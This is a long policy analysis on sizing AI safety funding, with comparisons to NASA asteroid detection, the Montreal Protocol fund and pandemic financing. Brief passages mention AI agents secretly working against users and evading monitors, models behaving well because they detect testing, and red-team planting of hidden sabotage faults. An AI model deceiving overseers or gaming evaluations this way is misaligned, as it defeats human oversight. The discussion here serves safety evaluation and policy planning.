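A funder can't observe a fall in existential risk directly, but it can break a claimed reduction into steps and test some of them. Suppose the risk from AI over a decade is 1%, a fifth of it comes from AI agents that secretly work against their users, a new monitor would stop 30% of those cases, and developers of half the world's advanced models would adopt it. The monitor would then lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points, which is worth up to $3 billion at the top of Linch's range. Testers could train agents to evade the monitor and count how many it catches. If it stopped only 10% of cases, the reduction would be 0.01 percentage points and the most the fund should pay would fall to $1 billion. The fund could also check adoption, and hold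 back part of the money until developers were using the monitor. The total risk and the share from such agents would still have to be estimated by judgement, so the fund should get those estimates from forecasters who have no stake in the project.

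## Setting aside a fixed share of AI budgets

A funder could also reserve a fixed share of its AI spending without estimating the risk. The best-known proposal of this kind is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper calls for large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use.

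### Why a third

Bengio and colleagues' one reason for proposing a third is that safety should get about as much money as capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. A third doesn't quite achieve that, since a company that spent the rest on capabilities would spend twice as much on them as on safety. No calculation shows that a third is better than a fifth or a half. They cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. If budgets were currently divided the same way, giving safety a third would increase its share at least elevenfold.

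The money would fund work such as ways to oversee systems that can mislead their testers, tests for dangerous abilities, methods for reducing bias, and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Besides grants, governments could offer prizes or promise to buy a product if somebody develops it. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time, but they expect more research to help, partly because so little has been done.

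In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of developers' computing power for customers and for transparent safety research, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The accord that six AI and chip companies signed with the White House a month later sets no such minimum.

### What the rule would require

Funding set as a fixed share of AI budgets grows with the industry. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, so funding fixed at a share of that spending would have quadrupled without a new negotiation. People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can also agree more easily on a share than on a value for δ₀ in Jones's model.

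For a public funder, the amount set aside depends mostly on what counts as the AI budget. A third of NIST's $55 million for AI research in 2026 is about $18 million, only $8 million more than CAISI can already get. A third of the $5 billion that the US administration pledged for AI in science would be about $1.7 billion, some 90 times as much and about 46 times the first round of Britain's Alignment Project. Nobody has shown that the field could spend that much well.

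The rule would require far more from the companies. A third of Anthropic's computing for research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would cost about $2 billion, compared with roughly $360 million at the 6% share that Soni reported. Over a year, Anthropic would have to spend about $4 billion, more than twice what all eleven philanthropic funders expected to give in 2026. The proposal is therefore mainly a rule for developers and is little help in deciding how large a public fund should be.

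A fixed share also ties safety funding to AI spending, when it should depend on the level of danger. If investment in AI collapsed, safety budgets would fall too, even though the models already in use would be as dangerous as before. A government that funded no AI research would owe nothing for safety, however exposed its citizens were to the risks.

### What counts as safety research

A company required to spend a third of its budget on safety can do more safety research or relabel work it already does as safety research. Suppose it spends 6% on research that is purely about safety and 20% on work that also improves its products, such as making models follow instructions more reliably. If both count, the company is already at 26% and needs only about 7 more percentage points. Bengio and colleagues include robustness on their list and note that some aspects of it improve as models get larger.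 A company could therefore present part of the cost of a larger training run as safety spending.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capabilities work for a related purpose, limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still works when companies reframe their activities to get around it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but then the company would get no credit for moving computing power into safety. They therefore exempt some narrowly defined safety and product work, and would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities work than capabilities work as harmless. A minimum share for safety needs the same bias towards counting work as capabilities. For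 example, Anthropic has chosen to count work that serves both aims equally as capabilities work.

Computing power is also an incomplete measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, according to Anthropic, some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A team of mathematicians may need very few chips, so a rule based on computing power would push a company towards large experiments, even where theory would be more useful. A rule based on money would count the mathematicians' salaries, but it would give companies more ways to move costs between categories.

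An auditor would currently have little reliable data to work with. Gan notes that the 6% figure relies on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic manages its computing power as one pool without assessing each workload separately. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That would be an improvement, but the evaluators would still need a definition written by someone outside the company.

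### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The nearest thing to a trial of a fixed share is OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team, which it set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the promise as 20% of the company's computing budget. Gan describes it more narrowly, as 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, used over four years.

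The difference is large, because a share of a fixed amount doesn't grow. Bengio and colleagues estimate that investment in training the most advanced models triples each year. If OpenAI's computing power grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total after three years.

The team lasted less than a year, and both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account is good evidence that the team sometimes lacked the computing power it needed, but it does not show how much of the 20% OpenAI had delivered. Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites reports that OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. An analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the limit for harmful persuasion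 in the company's own standards.

A four-year promise without yearly amounts is hard to enforce, since a company that falls behind can say it will catch up later. A law could fix this by requiring companies to set aside a stated share of each year's spending and publish an account of it, but the team's leaders had no such law to appeal to.

### A model of the trade-off

Gan asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. In the model, a developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, starting with 50%, 5% and 45%. The model covers a period of 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. The danger at any moment is

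λ = (h + k · v) · exp(−S)

Here h is the risk from each additional month that a model of a given capability is in use, k is the risk from each further step in capability, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress adds months of exposure to h but gives S more time to grow before the most dangerous models arrive.

Knowledge grows each month by

0.086 · (½ + ½ · √(s / 5%))

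where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety. At the starting share of 5%, knowledge halves the danger about every eight months. Because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns, nearly tripling the share to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.

A regulator then tries to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting how much customers lose. In the main case, this limit is 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. The table shows the results when customers supply all the extra computing power for safety. The last row applies Gan's equations to a constant third of research computing, the closest equivalent to the one-third proposal.

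| Rule | Safety as a share of research computing | Loss to customers | Probability of catastrophe, starting at 75% | Starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9% | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| Constant share | 23% | 11.5% | 58% | 16% |
| High share for 12 months, then low | 34%, then 9% | 11.5% | 52% | 14% |
| Twelve steps, falling over time | over 40%, falling to 9% | 11.5% | 51% | 14% |
| Constant third | 33% | about 25% | about 46% | about 12% |

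The falls from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14% are the same result, because in both cases the twelve-step rule removes almost half of the total danger over the period. The starting probabilities are assumptions. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also based the strength of safety research on that example, in which safety measures cut the probability to 40%, and interpreted this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start.

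Early spending helps because the knowledge it produces protects people from every later danger. Gan puts three quarters of the danger in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only the last three months under the model's equations. A constant third would lower the probability of catastrophe by about five points more than the twelve-step rule, but customers would lose more than twice as much. The two-stage rule also begins with about a third of research computing, but this is a coincidence. The best share would be higher if customers could lose more, so it still depends on how much people are willing to give up.

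### Customers or capability research

Developers could also take the extra computing power from capability research. Each percentage point moved delays the end of the period by about three days, and at Gan's main allocation it reduces the danger by 25% more than a point taken from customers. But customers have to wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research frees up when the period ends.

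The better source of extra safety computing therefore depends on how much of that computing power customers could use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95% at the end, delay would mean a large loss, and the extra should come from customers. Their share would stay at 45% if they could use none of it, and some of the extra should then come from capability research too. The break-even point is 63.5%.

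Other assumptions can reverse the answer. If capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, slowing it is cheaper than rationing customers, however much computing power customers could use. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. From these accounts, Gan concludes that the company should slow capability research before it rations customers further. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025, which would support the opposite conclusion if its customers could use most of the computing power that research released.

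The size of the benefit is much less certain than the choice of source. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, a constant rule close to the one in the table lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 98% to 97%. If the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months, the probability stays above 99%. The model also includes only one developer and represents its rivals with a 12-month limit on delay.

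The definition of safety research matters here too. If safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, a regulator who fixes constant shares before knowing how well safety research works loses at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best constant shares Gan tested. If it does, the loss can reach 5.9 points, because safety work then delays progress less and costs customers less, and a regulator who had known this would have required more of it.

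### Timing and computing power for a public fund

A fund that received a fixed share of AI spending would get most of its money late. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a constant one-third share would provide eight times as much computing power at the end of the 18 months as at the beginning. A government that wanted to spend early would have to start the fund with a large sum or let it borrow against future income. The case for spending early is weaker if safety research depends on the absolute amount of computing power, because more chips would be available later. In Gan's main case only the share matters, so waiting for more chips brings no advantage.

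Money may also be easier to find than computing power. Anthropic has told investors that demand for computing power has historically exceeded supply, and it buys most of its own under multi-year contracts. A fund that received cash during an emergency might find few chips to rent, so reserving capacity beforehand would make sense. The shortage is only partial. The research group Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is probably outside the leading developers, but it thinks those developers may capture a much larger share within a few years, which is another reason to sign contracts early.

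If a public fund rented computing power from a leading developer, the developer would choose which of its own uses to cut. It could serve fewer customers and leave capability research untouched, even where Gan's model implies that slowing it would be better. The fund can pay for more safety research, but a government would need regulation to control what the developer cuts.

The think tank IFP proposes a conditional alternative to a fixed share. Governments would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to be dangerous and set a threshold for each. Once developers passed a threshold, incentives would shift computing power and staff from that research to wider use of AI or to work on model safety and society's resilience. Unlike a fixed share, this ties the spending to danger. But if most of the danger comes in the last few months, as Gan assumes, a threshold would have to be low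 enough to leave time for the safety and resilience work. Some of the money would also have to be spent before any developer reached it.

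## Asteroid detection: a budget set by a target

A legislature can decide what result it wants and pay whatever that costs, instead of reserving a share of spending. The US Congress has set NASA targets of this kind for detecting dangerous asteroids. NASA came close to meeting the first target on time, on a few million dollars a year. It missed the second, which was much harder and which Congress had set without providing the money.

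### The two targets

In 1994 a House committee asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, all comets and asteroids more than 1 km across whose orbits cross the Earth's, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects of that size by 2008. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets, nearly all of them asteroids, that come close to the Earth's orbit. NASA chose 1 km because a smaller object could devastate a region but would probably not cause a worldwide catastrophe. NASA was close to the goal by 2009, according to the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), and has since met it.

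The second target became law on 30 December 2005. It gave NASA 15 years to catalogue 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, according to the text in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018). NASA had found 24% of them by September 2014 and about 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The NEO Surveyor space telescope is meant to bring the total to 90% within 10 to 12 years of starting work. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives a planned launch date of September 2027, so NASA would meet the target in the late 2030s, almost twenty years late.

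These percentages depend on an estimate of how many asteroids exist. Astronomers once estimated that there were about 2,000 near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across, then lowered the figure to about 1,100. The revision alone nearly doubled the percentage they had found.

### Where the 140 metres came from

The second target was based on NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003). Its team of astronomers and engineers sorted asteroids by size. For each size, they multiplied the yearly chance of an impact by the average number of people it would affect.

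The team estimated that an asteroid about 125 metres across hits the Earth every 8,300 years and destroys everything within 35 km. If 6 billion people were spread evenly over the planet, a circle of that size would contain about 45,000. Dividing by 8,300 gives an average of 5.5 deaths a year. Impacts at sea would flood the homes of another 7.5 people a year.

Larger asteroids would also disrupt the climate. The team assumed that one 1.6 km across would kill a tenth of humanity, and one 10 km across nine tenths. A 1.6 km asteroid hits once in 3.3 million years, so the 600 million deaths it would cause average more than 180 a year. The table covers some of the sizes and combines land, sea and climate effects.

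| Average diameter | One impact every | People affected a year, before any search | Still at risk after the first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 m | 1,600 years | 7 | 7 |
| 125 m | 8,300 years | 13 | 13 |
| 250 m | 42,000 years | 28 | 27 |
| 500 m | 220,000 years | 21 | 17 |
| 1 km | 1.1 million years | 8 | 4 |
| 1.6 km | 3.3 million years | 188 | 46 |
| 2 km | 5.6 million years | 217 | 35 |
| 5 km | 50 million years | 74 | 0 |
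| All sizes, including those not shown | | about 1,250 | about 295 |

The last column is a forecast for 2008. The team thought the remaining total could be anywhere from 81 to 1,105. These are long-run averages, and in almost every year asteroids kill nobody.

The team recommended removing 90% of the remaining risk from asteroids less than 1 km across, which would require NASA to find 90% of the potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 metres. About a fifth of near-Earth objects are potentially hazardous, meaning they can come within 7.5 million km of the Earth's orbit. Congress kept the 140-metre threshold but applied it to all near-Earth objects, many of which could not threaten the Earth for thousands of years. NASA could therefore miss the legal target even if it found 90% of the potentially hazardous objects.

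### Costs and benefits

The team valued a life at $1.6 million, the American value of a statistical life scaled down to average world income, and added $98,000 per person for lost property and output. At those values, the remaining risk costs about $500 million a year. The systems that could meet the target would cost $236 million to $397 million and take 7 to 20 years. Every telescope system compared paid for itself within its first year, except in a few cases with the lowest estimates of the hazard.

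The calculation overstates the benefit of the telescopes in some ways. More than half of the people at risk live on coasts that a tsunami might flood. The team thought that perhaps only a tenth of them would die, yet it seems to have valued all of them as deaths. Correcting for this lowers the yearly cost of the risk to about $280 million. The team also assumed that somebody would manage to deflect any asteroid found on a collision course, and it left out the cost of doing so.

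A project with a high average return can also earn a poor return on the last dollars spent. A 1-metre telescope in Hawaii would cost $35 million and produce $4.1 billion of benefits in its first ten years of operation. A space telescope of the same size near Venus's orbit would cost $328 million and produce $4.4 billion. The extra $293 million would therefore buy only about $230 million of extra benefits in that time. The case for the space telescope depends on counting later benefits too. Over twenty years the extra benefits grow to $1.7 billion, because a catalogue stays useful long after the search ends.

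NEO Surveyor now has a budget of $1.6 billion, four times the highest estimate from 2003, before adjusting for inflation. It would still be worth building, because it would pay for itself in six or seven years if it removed 90% of a risk that costs $280 million a year.

The two searches also show how quickly returns can diminish. The first cost NASA roughly $40 million over a decade and removed about three quarters of the risk, according to the 2003 forecast. Removing most of the rest will cost at least $1.6 billion, which is well over a hundred times as much per expected death prevented. If AI safety is similar, the first few billion dollars would do far more good than Jones's smooth curve implies.

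### How the money arrived

In 2009 NASA thought it would need $800 million to $1 billion over 12 to 15 years to meet the second target, according to *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says*. That is $53 million to $83 million a year, and it was getting less than $4 million. The table's figures come from Dreier (2019), *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, except the 2023 figure, which comes from the NASA Office of Inspector General.

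| Fiscal year | Planetary defence budget, $ million | Main activity or new plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | Searches with ground telescopes |
| 2012 | 20.4 | Plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | 40.5 | Plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2019 | 157 | DART, a test of deflection |
| 2023 | 135.5 | NEO Surveyor |

Dreier argues that the target did little to bring in this money, because the reasons for searching were the same in 2010 as in 2005. A National Research Council report in 2010 helped, but the first two large increases came when NASA needed to find asteroids for astronauts to visit. He thinks Congress took up DART largely because a laboratory in Maryland was running out of planetary missions to build. His evidence is mostly timing, though in its budget requests NASA cited human spaceflight as a reason for the increases.

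Delayed funding also made the work more expensive. NASA expected NEO Surveyor to need $174 million in 2023, but the project received $90 million. NASA had to replan the project, and its estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion while the launch slipped by about two years.

The programme has since grown to about $200 million a year, according to The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget, which pays for planetary defence, by 47%. Congress cut it by 1%, according to Kiraly (2026) in *You just saved NASA's budget*. The White House asked for a 46% cut for 2027. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee rejected most of that cut and set aside at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. A Senate subcommittee proposed slightly more for NASA science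 than in 2026, but by mid-November neither chamber had passed its bill, according to Smith (2026) in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. Congress protected NASA science as a whole, so this does not show that the asteroid target helped. NASA projects that planetary defence funding will fall sharply after 2027, with no new mission to follow NEO Surveyor.

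### Detection, deflection and exercises

Most of the money goes to detection. Besides the $1.6 billion for NEO Surveyor, NASA budgeted $41 million in 2025 for its observations programme, which runs ground surveys, tracks known asteroids and funds some deflection studies. In the only deflection test so far, the DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid in September 2022 and changed its orbit. Dreier's yearly figures for DART's cost add up to about $314 million, though about half of those figures were still plans when he wrote.

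Emergency exercises cost far less. NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency have held five since 2013, in which officials talk through their response to a hypothetical asteroid impact. The first led to a permanent working group of government agencies. NASA also has a rule for issuing warnings, which it applied in January 2025 when the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 passed 1%. A month later, new observations had reduced the chance to almost zero.

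It makes sense to spend most on detection, because an asteroid has to be found before anyone can deflect it. Decades of notice would allow a deflection that saved both people and buildings, while a few weeks would allow only an evacuation. But the lopsided budget has left gaps. As of May 2025, the office in charge had one full-time civil servant, and some of the older telescopes that will have to follow up NEO Surveyor's discoveries needed repairs.

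For AI the balance should probably be different. A search for asteroids will most likely find none on course to hit Earth, and for about a century people can then stop worrying about the ones it has found. A test that finds no danger in one AI model doesn't show that the next model is safe. AI developers could also cause a disaster before research had found a way to prevent it, so postponing preparedness until the research is finished is riskier for AI than for asteroids.

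### How far the comparison with AI holds

Asteroids and AI could both harm the whole world, and a catastrophe from either is unlikely in any given year, at least by most forecasts for AI. Protection from either is also a public good, so private buyers will not pay for enough of it.

The main difference is that astronomers can count asteroids and work out how often they hit the Earth. Nobody can observe a series of AI catastrophes, so a figure like Jones's 1% is a judgement. The 2003 team's highest estimate of the remaining risk was about 14 times its lowest, while the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of 35 on the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

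Asteroids also do not change in response to spending, but the risks from AI may. An AI model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested, and developers may release more powerful models once they believe their safeguards are better. Some safety research also speeds up AI development. A government could therefore meet its AI safety target while the danger grew.

### A target for AI safety

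The NASA Office of Inspector General says a useful goal should have a measure, a target and a time frame. The goal of finding 90% of large asteroids by 2020 meets that standard, but promises to increase international cooperation or continue routine work do not. Britain's budget for its AI Security Institute was set to keep existing work going, so by the same standard it has no measurable goal.

One possible target is for government testers, by 2028, to examine every new model above a certain level of capability before its release. Because there are so few leading developers, the number of tests would be manageable and the cost easy to estimate. But a weak test would count toward the target as much as a good one.

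A target closer to NASA's would measure the share of dangers that testers find. One team could train hidden faults into a set of models, such as a tendency to sabotage certain tasks, and other teams would have to find 90% of the faults by a given date. The score would be more certain than NASA's because the first team would know exactly how many faults there were, but planted faults might be easier to find than real ones. The missing 10% would also matter more than the asteroids NASA has not found, which are mostly small. The AI faults that testers miss could be the worst ones, because a model that is good at hiding its aims is both harder to catch and more dangerous.

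Preparedness is easier to measure. A government could require that nine in ten hospitals and power companies patch critical software flaws within a week of a fix being released, or that laboratories identify a new pathogen within a set number of days of its first appearance in wastewater. Exercises and surprise inspections could check both.

A government could turn such a target into a budget by asking several teams to propose ways of meeting it and comparing the costs, as NASA did with 28 alternatives. If it paid for the cheapest adequate plan, the fund's size would follow from the target. The legislature would have to approve the money together with the target, and for long enough to finish the work. It should also expect to revise the target often, because a level of capability that distinguishes the most dangerous models in 2026 may be ordinary two years later.

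## The ozone fund and the Pandemic Fund

When meeting a target requires work in more than a hundred countries, the usual way to estimate the budget is a needs assessment, which adds up the cost of what each country has to do. Donor governments then negotiate how much to contribute, usually every few years, in a process called a replenishment. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has worked this way since the 1990s. The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, was also based on estimates of what poorer countries lack, but it depends on voluntary pledges, and the needs it is meant to meet have no obvious limit.

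### How the ozone fund sets its size

The ozone layer shields living things from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, sets dates by which each country must stop making and using the chemicals that destroy the layer. Developing countries have later dates than rich ones and get help with the cost.

Two groups of chemicals are still in use. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage the ozone layer, and developing countries must cut their use by 97.5% by 2030. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments added them to the treaty at a 2016 meeting in Kigali, and most developing countries must cut their use by 10% by 2029.

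Every three years, governments ask a panel of technical experts to estimate what the next stage will cost. The latest estimate is in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The panel works out how much of each chemical a country still has to eliminate and multiplies it by a cost per kilogram. If a country's factories must give up 100 tonnes of a refrigerant at $10 a kilogram, the cost is $1 million. The panel then deducts 15%, because the fund does not pay for the foreign-owned share of a company, and adds about 9.6% for the agencies that run the projects, which brings the total to about $930,000.

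The ozone fund pays only the extra cost of complying with the treaty (the "incremental cost"), including converting a production line, paying for patents, training technicians and retiring equipment early. Rich countries contribute in proportion to their shares of the United Nations budget, but none pays more than 22% of the total. An executive committee meets twice a year in Montreal to approve projects, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. It signs multi-year agreements with each country and pays in instalments. In plans to phase out HCFCs, it holds back a tenth of the money for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners until the final year.

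The table gives the panel's estimate from May 2026 for the years 2027 to 2029.

| Item | Low estimate, $ million | High estimate, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the HCFC phase-out | 451 | 573 |
| Reducing HFCs | 702 | 1,053 |
| National ozone offices and running costs | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282 | 1,755 |

More than half of the gap between the two totals comes from timing. The panel estimated the cost of all nine years of HFC cuts together and offered two payment schedules. One puts about $270 million more into the first three years and about that much less into the next six, so the nine-year cost is almost the same.

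The rest of the gap comes from assumptions about cost. For HCFCs, the panel used the cost of past projects, which gave an estimate about a fifth lower than the fund's official guidelines would have. Countries have only begun their HFC plans, so the panel had no such record for HFCs and used the guidelines, with its own experts' advice where the guidelines had gaps. It also warned that two of its simplifications could together leave the total about 15% too low.

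### What the ozone money achieved

By the end of 2025 the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, or about $420,000 a project. The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Only part of this reduction is due to the fund, because rich countries made their cuts without it and the treaty made the cuts compulsory. But poorer countries would have had much less reason to accept compulsory cuts if they had had to pay the full cost themselves.

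The record on HFCs is encouraging but short. World production and use peaked in 2023, and almost all countries have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million. But the first target for developing countries was only a freeze, so the 10% cut will be a better test.

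Scientists can also check countries' reports by measuring the gases in the air. These measurements show that emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making one common refrigerant, are well above the reported amounts. In November 2026 governments asked for more analysis of the gap and encouraged countries to share their data. AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, where all the world's emissions eventually show up, so a fund that paid developers or governments to reduce a danger would need inspectors to check whether they had.

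### The 2026 shortfall

In 2023 the panel estimated that the fund would need about $1 billion over the following three years, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on treaty negotiations. Governments agreed on $965 million, the largest replenishment ever, but $429 million of that was carried over from earlier years. New contributions were $526 million, about half of the estimate.

The next round went worse. After talks in July 2026, governments asked the panel for more scenarios, including one that allowed for how much extra money small countries could absorb, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment*. The panel's later estimate was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, recommended about $965 million again,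 according to KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November governments settled on $695 million, 41% to 57% of the panel's estimate. Only $360 million of that is new money, the smallest amount since the fund's first three years.

Donors were short of money, but the United States had also argued in 2025, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, that the previous replenishment was too high and that the executive committee would probably approve not much more than half of it. The $335 million carried over into the new period is about a third of the previous budget, which suggests that the fund had trouble spending its money on time, though less than the United States predicted.

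The panel's estimate may be right even though spending has been slow. If the fund covers the HCFC phase-out and running costs first, only $115 million is left for HFCs, even with the panel's low figures from May. That is about a sixth of the lowest estimate for the HFC work. The Ozone Secretariat describes the package as adequate. Countries' obligations were not reduced along with the budget, so their reports for 2029 and 2030 will help to show whether it was enough. If many countries miss their targets, the panel was probably closer to the right figure than the donors were.

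### Pandemic insurance that paid late

Before the Pandemic Fund, the World Bank tried to fund outbreak responses through insurance. It set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after aid was slow to arrive in the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014. One part held cash, and the other bought protection from investors, who earned interest on special bonds and lost some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. Donor governments paid the premiums, and the payouts would go to the world's poorest countries.

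Insurance payments depended on the numbers of cases and deaths and on how many countries an outbreak had reached. For Ebola, the first payment of $45 million required 250 deaths and spread beyond one country, as Strohecker reports. An epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo then killed more than 2,000 people, but the insurance did not pay because too few cases were across the border. The cash part did pay, and Insurance Insider ILS's *World Bank’s PEF pays out additional $30mn for Ebola crisis* reports a further $30 million from it.

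Seven conditions had to hold at the same time before the facility could pay for Covid-19, and the rules allowed no payment until 12 weeks after the outbreak began. The last condition was met on 17 April 2020 (Meenan, *The future of pandemic financing*), when the disease had already killed well over 100,000 people worldwide. The facility paid $195.84 million, and the last of the money reached the countries by 30 September (World Bank 2020). The Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group called the funding "small and not rapid" in *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*. The facility closed in April 2021.

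The delay was partly deliberate. Investors take on more risk when a bond pays out early, so they want higher interest or don't buy it. An early payout can also go to an outbreak that would have died down anyway, leaving nothing for the next one. The rules also suited a slow, deadly disease like Ebola. Freethink's *Why aren’t the World Bank’s pandemic bonds helping fight COVID-19?* points out that the coronavirus had reached dozens of countries before a second country recorded its twentieth death.

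Donors had paid $115 million in premiums for three years of cover, and got back only $1.70 for each dollar in the worst pandemic for a century. *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, an opinion article in Devex, argues that insurance against such a rare disaster should ordinarily pay out far more than its premiums. It recommends simpler rules, with smaller payouts made sooner and more often, and concedes that these would cost donors more.

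The same choice would arise in an emergency fund for AI. If the rules required a certain number of deaths or amount of damage, the money might arrive after an attack by AI agents had spread through hospitals and power companies. Rules based on the Hugging Face hack might not fit the next incident. A safer design would release a first payment as soon as, say, two national testing institutes agreed that an AI system was out of its operators' control, although some alarms would be false. Some countries avoid fixed triggers by keeping national epidemic reserves that officials can release on their own judgement.

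### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund pays for preparedness, so it can make grants before an outbreak. The grants go mainly to disease surveillance, laboratories and health worker training. It awarded $338 million in its first round and $547 million in its second, of which $129 million went quickly to ten countries affected by mpox, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund allocates second round of grants to boost pandemic preparedness*. A third round in February 2026 added $499.6 million for 20 projects. This brought the total to 67 projects in 128 countries, according to the Pandemic Fund (2026).

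The three rounds total about $1.4 billion, or $11 million per country. By comparison, the pandemic measures in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $30 billion a year for the United States alone. In DevelopmentAid's *The Pandemic Fund announces third round of funding*, Priya Basu, who runs the fund, says demand has far exceeded the available money. Requests are only a rough guide to need, though, because a government may ask for less than it needs if it expects a small grant, or for more if it expects the fund to cut its request.

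The Pandemic Fund tries to make up for its small size by attracting other money. Its third round of grants came with more than $4 billion from recipient governments and international partners, about $8 for every dollar granted. Some of that would probably have gone to health projects anyway. If half would have, the grants brought in about $4 of extra money per dollar, which would still be a good result. Nobody can observe what the governments would have spent without the grants, so the fund's true effect could be much smaller than $8 per dollar.

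The Pandemic Fund has also changed how it chooses countries. A competition favours governments with enough staff to write a good proposal, and these are often not the ones with the weakest health systems. In April 2026 the fund opened a fourth round of up to $244 million for countries with high risks and large gaps that had not yet received a grant of their own. It picked the eligible countries using a measure that combines risk and need, and its board agreed to set aside a sum for each in advance and to accept applications over a whole year. This is closer to the ozone fund's method than an open competition is, but the board still divides a sum that donors have already fixed, whereas the ozone panel calculates the total from the countries' duties.

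### Why the two funds differ

The Pandemic Fund awarded more in its first three rounds than governments agreed for the ozone fund in 2024–26, but it looks much worse funded because its job is much larger and has no end. A factory that has switched refrigerants seldom needs to switch back, and the ozone panel expects costs to fall to between $600 million and $700 million in 2033–35. A disease laboratory, however, needs staff and supplies every year, and even a country with excellent laboratories could always prepare for another virus.

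The ozone treaty also sets a date for each cut in a short list of substances. If a developing country misses the date because the money did not come, everybody can see it, and the donors lose part of the protection they paid for. The Pandemic Fund has no similar schedule. A country that goes another year without a surveillance system usually suffers no visible harm, so a donor can postpone its pledge without much embarrassment.

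Affordable substitutes help too. UNIDO, the UN agency that runs many of the ozone projects, says that some manufacturers in Brazil have converted whole product lines at their own expense, beyond what the fund paid for. UNIDO has an interest in presenting its projects well, but the claim is plausible because companies want to keep selling in countries that are banning the old chemicals. Health ministries have no similar commercial incentive to improve their laboratories.

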